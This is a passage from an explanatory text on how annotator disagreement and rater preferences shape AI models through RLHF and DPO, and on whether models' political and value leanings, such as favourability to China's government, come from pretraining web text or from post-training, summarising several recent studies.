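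Some questions also have a right answer, whatever the annotators think. If two of three doctors overlook a tumour on a scan, the patient still has a tumour, and a training target of one third would be wrong. A majority vote would be worse, and Xu and Jurgens warn that on complex tasks the majority can outvote the real experts. A developer should seek better evidence, such as a biopsy, or give more weight to doctors whose past diagnoses proved correct. Reliability weighting makes much more sense here than for judging whether a joke is offensive.

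A deployed system must usually still make a single decision, such as whether to delete a forum post that 38% of members find offensive. But knowing the share can change that decision. Suppose that leaving a post up harms each person who finds it offensive twice as much as deleting it harms each person who doesn't. The forum should then delete any post that more than a third of its members find offensive, including this one. A model trained on majority labels from panels of 101 would predict a share close to zero, so the forum would leave the post up.

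Developers can put off choosing a rule by storing each annotator's labels. The plausibility dataset includes the individual ratings along with three summaries: the 70% rule, the distribution of labels and MACE's estimates. Anyone who disagrees with those rules can apply another to the same ratings, which would be impossible if the dataset contained only the majority labels.

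## How raters' preferences shape chatbots

Few questions that people ask a chatbot have one correct answer that an annotator could supply as a label. "How do I tell my boss I'm leaving?" has many acceptable answers, and hardly anyone could write down rules for scoring them. But most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore have raters read a prompt with two or more answers from a model, then choose the best or score each one. These preference data guide much of post-training.

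Like labels, these ratings come from particular people, who often disagree. The usual training methods can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that a narrow majority of raters prefers, so a minority's view can disappear even if the developer never takes a majority vote.

### From ratings to a trained chatbot

The best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), starts by training a reward model to score answers. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

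```
Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many raters judged the same pair, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's. The trained reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen.

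The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to the model it started from. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

```
average score − β × distance from the starting model
```

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from the starting model's. β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty matters because reward models make mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Gao and others showing that training too hard against an imperfect reward model can make a chatbot's true performance worse.

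This objective has an exact solution. For any two answers to the same prompt, it gives

```
final odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)
```

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. The gap between the scores can be calculated from the final odds, so a separate reward model is unnecessary. DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. In theory, both methods lead to the same chatbot.

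### How a narrow majority becomes near-certainty

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with careful caveats. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the final odds in favour of the direct answer are exp(ln(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained chatbot gives the direct answer about 98% of the time.

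*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, in general, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the chatbot would give answer A, again from equal starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
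|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Keeping every rating, instead of taking a majority vote, does not stop a chatbot from favouring the more popular answer. Training on soft labels rewards a classifier for matching the share of raters who chose each label, but a chatbot is rewarded for scoring highly, and it scores highest by nearly always giving the answer that more raters prefer.

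The result also depends on how often the starting model gave the direct answer. If it had done so only 5% of the time, the same ratings would raise that to 75%. The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training uses a limited number of examples and often stops earlier, so the actual shift may be smaller.

Amplifying the majority's preference can be useful when the minority is wrong. If 60% of raters recognise a correct calculation and 40% misread it, users are better off with a chatbot that gives the correct one 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably often because of random error. But when people differ in taste or values, amplification hides a real division of opinion. It can also make writing repetitive, because a slight preference for one of two synonyms becomes a strong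 one.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the chatbot close to the starting model and one, with weight α, that rewards variety. This raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α, so setting α to 1 would preserve the 60:40 split. In tests on models with seven billion parameters, higher values of α made answers more varied and helped on hard maths problems when the model had 128 attempts. But ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the quality of answers eventually fell as α rose, so they recommend a compromise. With α at 0.2, one of the settings they tried, a 60% preference would still become 88%.

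The position paper with the 60:40 example proposes that models learn each user's preferences instead. That could satisfy both camps on a matter of style, but it requires information about each user. It also helps little with text that everyone reads, such as a chatbot's summary at the top of a search page.

### Biases that raters share

Ferrara and colleagues tested what happens to a preference that most raters share but is unrelated to quality. They took pairs of chatbot answers and signed each answer with a first name that Americans associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. Most had a built-in bias towards women's names and names associated with Black people, though a third had the opposite bias on race.

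When two answers differed only in the name, simulated voters chose the one with a name associated with Black people about 67% of the time. The researchers used DPO to train two models on these votes, one with half a billion parameters and the other with eight billion. Training raised the probability the models gave such names from 52% to 99%, and the probability they gave women's names from 50% or slightly less to over 96%. Because the voters were simulated, the experiment shows how training affects models when raters share a bias, but not how common such a bias is among real raters.

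The researchers also used 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. An answer at least one and a half times as long as its rival won about 73% of the time, and so did an answer with formatting such as headings or bullet points over one without. Yet training affected the two features very differently:

| Model size | Average length before | Average length after | Formatted answers before | Formatted answers after |
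|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 58% | 62% |
| 8 billion parameters | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 56% | 57% |

The changes in formatting were no larger than the variation between training runs. A developer would not have predicted from the strength of raters' preferences alone that one feature would change so much more than the other.

Longer answers are also sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If every rater's bias towards long answers were a little stronger, and the true value of length were lower by the same amount, every vote would be exactly as likely as before. Researchers can tell from votes that one rater favours length more than another does, but somebody has to decide how much the chatbot should favour it.

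The researchers' method makes that decision explicit. The developer names a feature, and the training program estimates the annotators' bias towards it separately from the quality of the answers. By default, this keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, although the developer can set a different target. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the extra length. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on whichever group is worst served, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the names, because a bias that every group shares does not show up as a difference between groups. The researchers' method leaves in place any bias the developer has not thought to name, which is an important limitation.

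*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions, not just raters' beliefs, can shift all raters' judgements in the same direction. For example, raters with too little time might all choose whichever answer looks more thorough. The paper gives a plausible account of how working conditions could affect chatbot behaviour but does not measure the size of the effect.

### Training on one group's ratings at a time

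*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who does the rating by training separate models on different groups' ratings. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, making 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts concerned gender, and many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering.

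The groups rated the same set of answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal, with agreement scores for toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) of only 0.33 to 0.44.

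The researchers turned the ratings into pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Within each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. These are the average differences across the seven models:

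| Whose ratings trained the models | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Since the models in each comparison differed only in whose ratings they were trained on, this is good evidence that the choice of raters affects a chatbot's behaviour. The effects are small, however. A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware.

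It is less clear that the models trained on liberal and white participants' ratings were *better*. Black and conservative participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than other participants did, so they may have had a different idea of emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect an idea closer to that of liberal and white participants. The researchers checked these scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but two experts cannot represent all the groups. Having members of each group rate the finished models would have been a better test.

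### How much the method of combining ratings matters

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity, using ratings from all participants, with about three raters per answer. The middle column gives estimates based on the study's totals, because the researchers do not say how many training pairs each method produced.

| Method | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity score |
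|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating also supplied about three times as much data, so the comparison is not a fair test of that conclusion. Requiring unanimity left even less data than majority vote, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Its poor result may mean only that the models had too little to learn from.

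Averaging, majority vote and random selection each gave one label per answer, so they can be compared more fairly with each other. Averaging did much better than majority vote and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it doesn't preserve disagreement either. One likely reason is that three raters with five options will often each pick a different one. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority vote did little better than picking one rater. An average uses all three ratings even when no two match. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against using majority votes on five-point scales with so few raters, but little evidence that keeping minority views makes chatbots safer.

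Unequal dataset size also complicates the researchers' comparison of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, 0.225 with three categories and 0.198 with two, but the two-category version had less data because it left out neutral ratings. The training method mattered more than the scale or the group of raters. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, lowered it by only 0.020 with a dataset of the same size.

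### Answers too alike to choose between

Raters can only choose from the answers they see. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss", and one rater would prefer a reply that draws comfort from faith, while another would prefer a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, the religious rater can't record that preference, so the developer can't recover it by combining the ratings more carefully.

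Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between four answers. The researchers selected three to express opposite values or a balance between them, and the fourth was a standard answer from the model Llama 3.3.

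The analysis used two dimensions from international research on values: one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely around a balanced centre. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, all of them gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range.

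That percentage may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's standard answer, so it gives less weight to people who were happy with a model's usual output. Some of the other 59% of scores may also lie close to the centre, just outside the models' range. The models' answers to the same prompts were less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and security values.

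The effect on preference data is easier to establish. Developers typically show raters up to four answers, generated by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. More randomness did not reliably raise these shares, because it changes the wording more than the values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

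They also tested whether this affects what models learn, by using each kind of answer set to try to train or prompt models towards each end of the two dimensions. Four standard methods worked poorly with ordinary answer sets, even when the answers came from 21 different models, and all four worked substantially better with the deliberately varied sets. This remedy is easy to apply, but varied answers help only if they differ in ways that matter to raters. The researchers have used varied sets to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons. The two dimensions don't cover everything people disagree about, but they are among the most prominent differences in values worldwide, so a method that misses them probably misses others too.

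Varied answers create a different problem if raters must pick a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let participants accept as many answers as they liked, and across 321 rating events they most often accepted several. Picking one winner would have discarded other answers that a majority also accepted, and a reward model would then learn to score those answers lower, as if raters had disliked them. With so few events, the study can show that the problem exists but not how common it is in commercial data.

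### Whose opinions reward models reward

Companies rarely publish their raters' identities, but anyone can test a reward model that its developer has released. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and recorded how each model scored each option. Yang then converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100 and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

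The seven models tended to rank the groups similarly. The correlation between their rankings averaged 0.67, and reached 0.91 for income groups but was only 0.05 for US citizenship. On average, the models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed its scores, and often made the match slightly worse.

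These results don't show that Southern raters shaped the models, because some of the leanings may come from the base models that developers build reward models on. Converting the scores into percentages may also have influenced the ranking. If a model gives all options similar scores, the percentages are nearly equal, and the model will seem closest to whichever group is most divided. Several models could then produce the same ranking of groups without favouring the same opinions.

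Yang also argues that reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same chatbot. But the formula for the final odds depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction, so two such models could have very different effects. Yang did not train any chatbots on the seven models, and collected most of the data in 2024. The study is a reason to check a reward model before using it, but it provides little evidence about the chatbots people use now.

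### What raters are for

Whether a group of raters is skewed depends on whose judgement the developer wants. A company that hires only people who agree with its managers has a badly unrepresentative sample of the public, but perhaps a very good sample of its managers' opinions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three views of what raters contribute:

- They can *extend the designers' judgement* to cases that the designers have no time to consider themselves.
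- They can give *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks.
- They can hold *authority*, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

Each view implies a different way to choose raters and handle disagreement. The table separates the two kinds of evidence and includes tasks for which Coyne recommends each approach.

| What raters provide | Whom to choose | What to do when they disagree | Suitable task |
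|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | People who decide as the designers would | Treat it as error | Choosing a chatbot's tone |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Look for the correct answer, for example by majority vote | Checking a medicine's dosage |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Record the share who hold each view | Judging whether a phrase is offensive |
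| Authority | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure | Deciding whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy |

All three views appear in published work. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of their InstructGPT models that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a panel.

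Problems arise when a developer combines conflicting views of the raters' role. A company might recruit a cross-section of the public to speak for everyone, then dismiss raters who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions can cause similar problems. If some raters apply company policy and others give their own opinions, the reward model will learn a mixture of standards. Coyne also warns that a company could avoid responsibility for harm by presenting its chatbot's behaviour as the public's choice while keeping control of the result.

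Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality, with raters and instructions suited to it. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne's argument is conceptual, so it does not show that chatbots built this way would be better. But separating the qualities is useful because hiring more diverse raters is sometimes the wrong remedy; for example, pharmacists would be better at checking dosages than a cross-section of the public.

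Even when a representative sample of raters is the right choice, it does not guarantee a representative chatbot. Suppose 60% of the sample want the chatbot to state a position on a controversial issue and 40% want it to stay neutral. As with the direct and careful answers, training could lead the chatbot to state a position about 98% of the time. This result is roughly what the raters voted for if they hold authority and have agreed to majority rule. But if the developer wanted evidence of what the community thinks, training has made a divided community seem almost unanimous.

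## Whether political and value leanings come from web text or from later training

Preference training can make a chatbot almost always give an answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred. But the chatbot may have already leaned towards that answer because of the web pages it learned from in pretraining. A developer who wants to change a leaning needs to know where it came from. Filtering billions of pages will achieve little if a few thousand example answers are responsible, and new ratings may not remove a leaning learned from the web.

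Researchers have usually blamed web text for models' political and value leanings. In 2023, for example, Feng and colleagues traced political slants in language models to their pretraining text. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the source. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, that governments already influence chatbots through the text they put on the web. Bladon and Bent reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attributing models' preferences between countries to post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that leanings from before post-training can survive it.

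### Chinese state media in web text

China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as articles. Waight and colleagues compared 530,694 of these articles, plus 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, with about 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection drawn from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that human checkers generally suspected copying.

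About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues report that the matches, which include copies of state text on any website, outnumber Chinese Wikipedia's own pages by about 41 to 1. When they also counted copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Counting websites instead of copied text gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-2 for the web addresses of state media outlets and found them on 0.2% of Chinese pages. This is compatible with the CulturaX result, because only 12% of the matches there came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the two studies used different collections and lists of sites. But a developer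 who blocked only official outlets would miss most of the state-scripted text.

State media can make up far more of the text in smaller languages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages. These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, which supplied all of the state media pages in Nynorsk. In Uyghur, about 59% of the state media pages came from outlets under government control.

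In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%. The recent jump in their share of state media happened mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models had memorised state text. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state phrases were very probably in the models' training data.

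### Adding state news to a model's training

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. Each copy learned from one of three kinds of text: government-scripted news, unscripted articles in state-controlled media, or other Chinese web text. The researchers matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They then gave every version, including the original, the same post-training in English. The table summarises how the models answered one question in Chinese.

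| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government concentrates power |
| Government-scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |
| Other state-controlled news | No, China has a hybrid system |
| Other Chinese web text | Yes, under the Communist Party's leadership |

The researchers picked this question as an illustration. For the full test, they asked 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each new answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. An unchanged model would score about 50%. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model scored almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Because the unscripted news covered similar topics, the scripted articles' wording or slant probably explains the extra effect.

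The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The effect may also be smaller in commercial models. Llama 2's original training data contained so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could have been a large part of what it learned about Chinese politics, and models tend to remember recent training text better than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The leaning survived post-training, but that training used general English instructions, which presumably contained little about China. Training the model specifically to discuss Chinese politics differently might have removed it.

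### Training from scratch

Experiments that train a model from random weights avoid the influence of earlier training. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Indonesian language model this way on six mixtures of text. They tested it on 544 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that confirmed a local stereotype (such as Sundanese people being friendly) and one that contradicted it (such as their being cold). The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

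The model scored 58.5% after training on web text from Common Crawl, 55.5% after Wikipedia and 54.6% after news articles. None of the versions had any post-training, so a preference for stereotypes can develop from text alone. It is less certain that web text is worse than news, because the gap between them is about 21 of the 544 pairs and the researchers report only one training run for each mixture.

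Chance could produce a gap that size. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models' scores on a similar test in English varied by 3.9 percentage points. They also compared 25 models with different pretraining data and found no simple pattern. On a second test, a model trained on a mixture of two collections scored 63.5%, higher than models trained on either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Many stereotypes are probably common enough that any large collection of web text contains them.

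Adding Javanese and Sundanese text to Hanif and colleagues' mixtures generally increased the preference for stereotypes. The exception was in Indonesian, where the web mixture with the most local text scored lower. Finished models also fit the general trend. Sailor2, built from Qwen 2.5 with further training on Southeast Asian languages, scored 6.1 points higher than Qwen on average. Better coverage of a language can therefore bring more of its speakers' prejudices into a model.

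### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of state influence. A model asked a question in Chinese probably draws more on Chinese text. If state media have influenced it, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide their original language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the one originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When language models judged the answers instead, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The results were similar for questions that real users had asked. These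 tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers found the same pattern in the newest models available when their paper came out.

Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each has at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language, so its media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the own-language answer was slightly more critical.

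This is a correlation, and several things could explain it. Censorship may remove criticism from the web, which would have a similar effect to adding praise. Some languages might also produce more positive answers in general, but the researchers largely ruled this out by asking about China and the United States in the same languages. Post-training is a harder problem, because all these models had already been through it. If a developer used different kinds of example answers in Vietnamese and English, the model might answer differently in the two languages regardless of what the web contained.

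A model's developer also seems to affect its leanings. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions when answering in Chinese. Both developers could draw on much the same Chinese web, so their choices in later training may explain the difference, although they may also have selected different pages.

### Before and after post-training

To see what post-training adds, Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the post-trained versions from the same developers. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three came from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The researchers gave the models short accounts of conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers. They also asked which country had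 acted *less* justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

They measured preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model chooses China over the other country. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. The Chinese models had these averages in English:

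| Model | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent count six of the seven models as moving towards their maker's side, and conclude that the preferences originate in post-training.

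The pattern across companies is weak evidence. If each model had an even chance of moving either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, and GLM's base model behaved so unusually that it may already have had some post-training.

"The maker's side" is also imprecise. For the Western models, it means only that they moved against China. Mistral, the French model, disfavoured France when it answered in English (−1.46). Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, also found that local development does not guarantee a local outlook. A model built in Abu Dhabi described the Middle East from a Western outsider's viewpoint more than GPT-4 did, though the two models differed in size and another AI model did the scoring.

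A base model may have learned a preference and still score near neutral, because base models continue text and may not apply what they have learned to a multiple-choice question. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its choice between them means little. The other six base models gave them at least 99%, so their answers can be interpreted. Even so, Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might bring out an existing preference instead of creating one.

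The format of the question also affected the results. When Qwen had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, it chose China and the other country almost equally often, and its average fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Other models' preferences grew stronger in the same format. These numbers are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a chatbot would take sides in an ordinary conversation.

A test with invented countries suggests how pretraining and post-training might work together. The post-trained version of Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and disfavoured "Bretherland" (−1.03), while the post-trained version of Mistral favoured Bretherland. Few if any post-training examples can have mentioned either place. The models probably learned in pretraining which names sound Chinese or English, and post-training may have influenced which kind of name they favoured.

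Bladon and Bent repeated the test in Chinese, and all seven *base* models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would move the same way only one time in 64. This supports the idea that models pick up a leaning from Chinese text before any post-training. But they had an AI model translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the base models may have been continuing what looked like state news.

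The effect of language was less regular after post-training. Five of the seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but Qwen's score for China fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese. In French it fell further, by 2.02, while Mistral's score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45. An audit in English can therefore miss the leaning that users meet in another language, or even show the opposite one.

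### Identical ratings, different starting models

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to match raters' choices, so the reward model's leanings could come from the raters or from the existing model. Christian and colleagues designed a way to separate the two influences.

Researchers had reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while one built on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships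 lower. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

The researchers trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

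Since only the starting model differed, this is strong evidence that identical ratings can produce reward models with different values. It does not identify the text that made Llama and Gemma differ, and the difference could also come from their designs. The starting models in the controlled test had already been through their developers' post-training, although the match with the pretrained versions suggests that the leanings predate it. Preferring "freedom" to "love" in a one-word answer is also very different from taking a side in a political dispute.

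### How the three findings fit together

The studies held different things constant and measured different leanings:

| Study | What stayed the same | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | Starting model and post-training | Extra Chinese text | Favourability to China's government |
| Bladon and Bent | Model family | Whether the model had post-training | Taking sides in conflicts |
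| Christian and colleagues | Preference data and settings | Starting model | Scores for words about values |

These results are compatible, since extra text and post-training can both change a model's leanings. Post-training does not seem to erase earlier leanings, because identical preference data still produced noticeably different reward models. But Qwen's large shift suggests that pretraining does not permanently fix a model's behaviour either.

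All three findings would make sense if text gives a model many possible leanings and post-training selects or strengthens some of them. The formula for preference training shows how a small leaning could grow. Suppose a base model gives a pro-government answer 52% of the time and a critical one 48% of the time, a log-odds of +0.08, which Bladon and Bent's test would show as neutral. Suppose also that a reward model built on the same base model inherits the leaning and scores the pro-government answer 0.2 higher. If β, the weight that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The finished chatbot then gives the pro-government answer 89% of the time, a log-odds of +2.08.

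In this invented example, almost all of the change happens during post-training, although the leaning came from web text. Raters with a slight preference for the pro-government answer could produce the same result. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot distinguish these two cases.

Different leanings may also come from different stages of training. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions, which state media discuss constantly. Bladon and Bent's scenarios leave out subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and describe generic incidents that could involve any two countries. Web text may contain little that indicates who was right in such an incident, so post-training could have more influence on a model's answers.

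### Following one model through every stage

Bladon and Bent suggest testing *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, as the next step. The developers of the open OLMo models publish checkpoints from every stage along with the training data, and other researchers have begun to use them.

Most of the change in models' stereotypes comes early in training. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo and other models by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. Stereotypes whose words often occurred together in the pretraining text also tended to be stronger in the model. Hanif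 and colleagues' results look similar. For seven widely used models, overall scores in Indonesian differ by only one to three percentage points between the base and post-trained versions.

These tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, and a chatbot can learn to avoid saying something without assigning it a lower probability. The opinions chatbots express seem to change much more in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers, then asked them 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on answers from real ChatGPT conversations raised a small Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With the other set, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose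 by 15 points.

Later preference training usually changed these stances less. DPO shifted them by at most 13 points on three topics, though another method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same stance, so the model learns little about which stance to take. When the researchers used pairs with opposing stances, preference training did change the model's stances.

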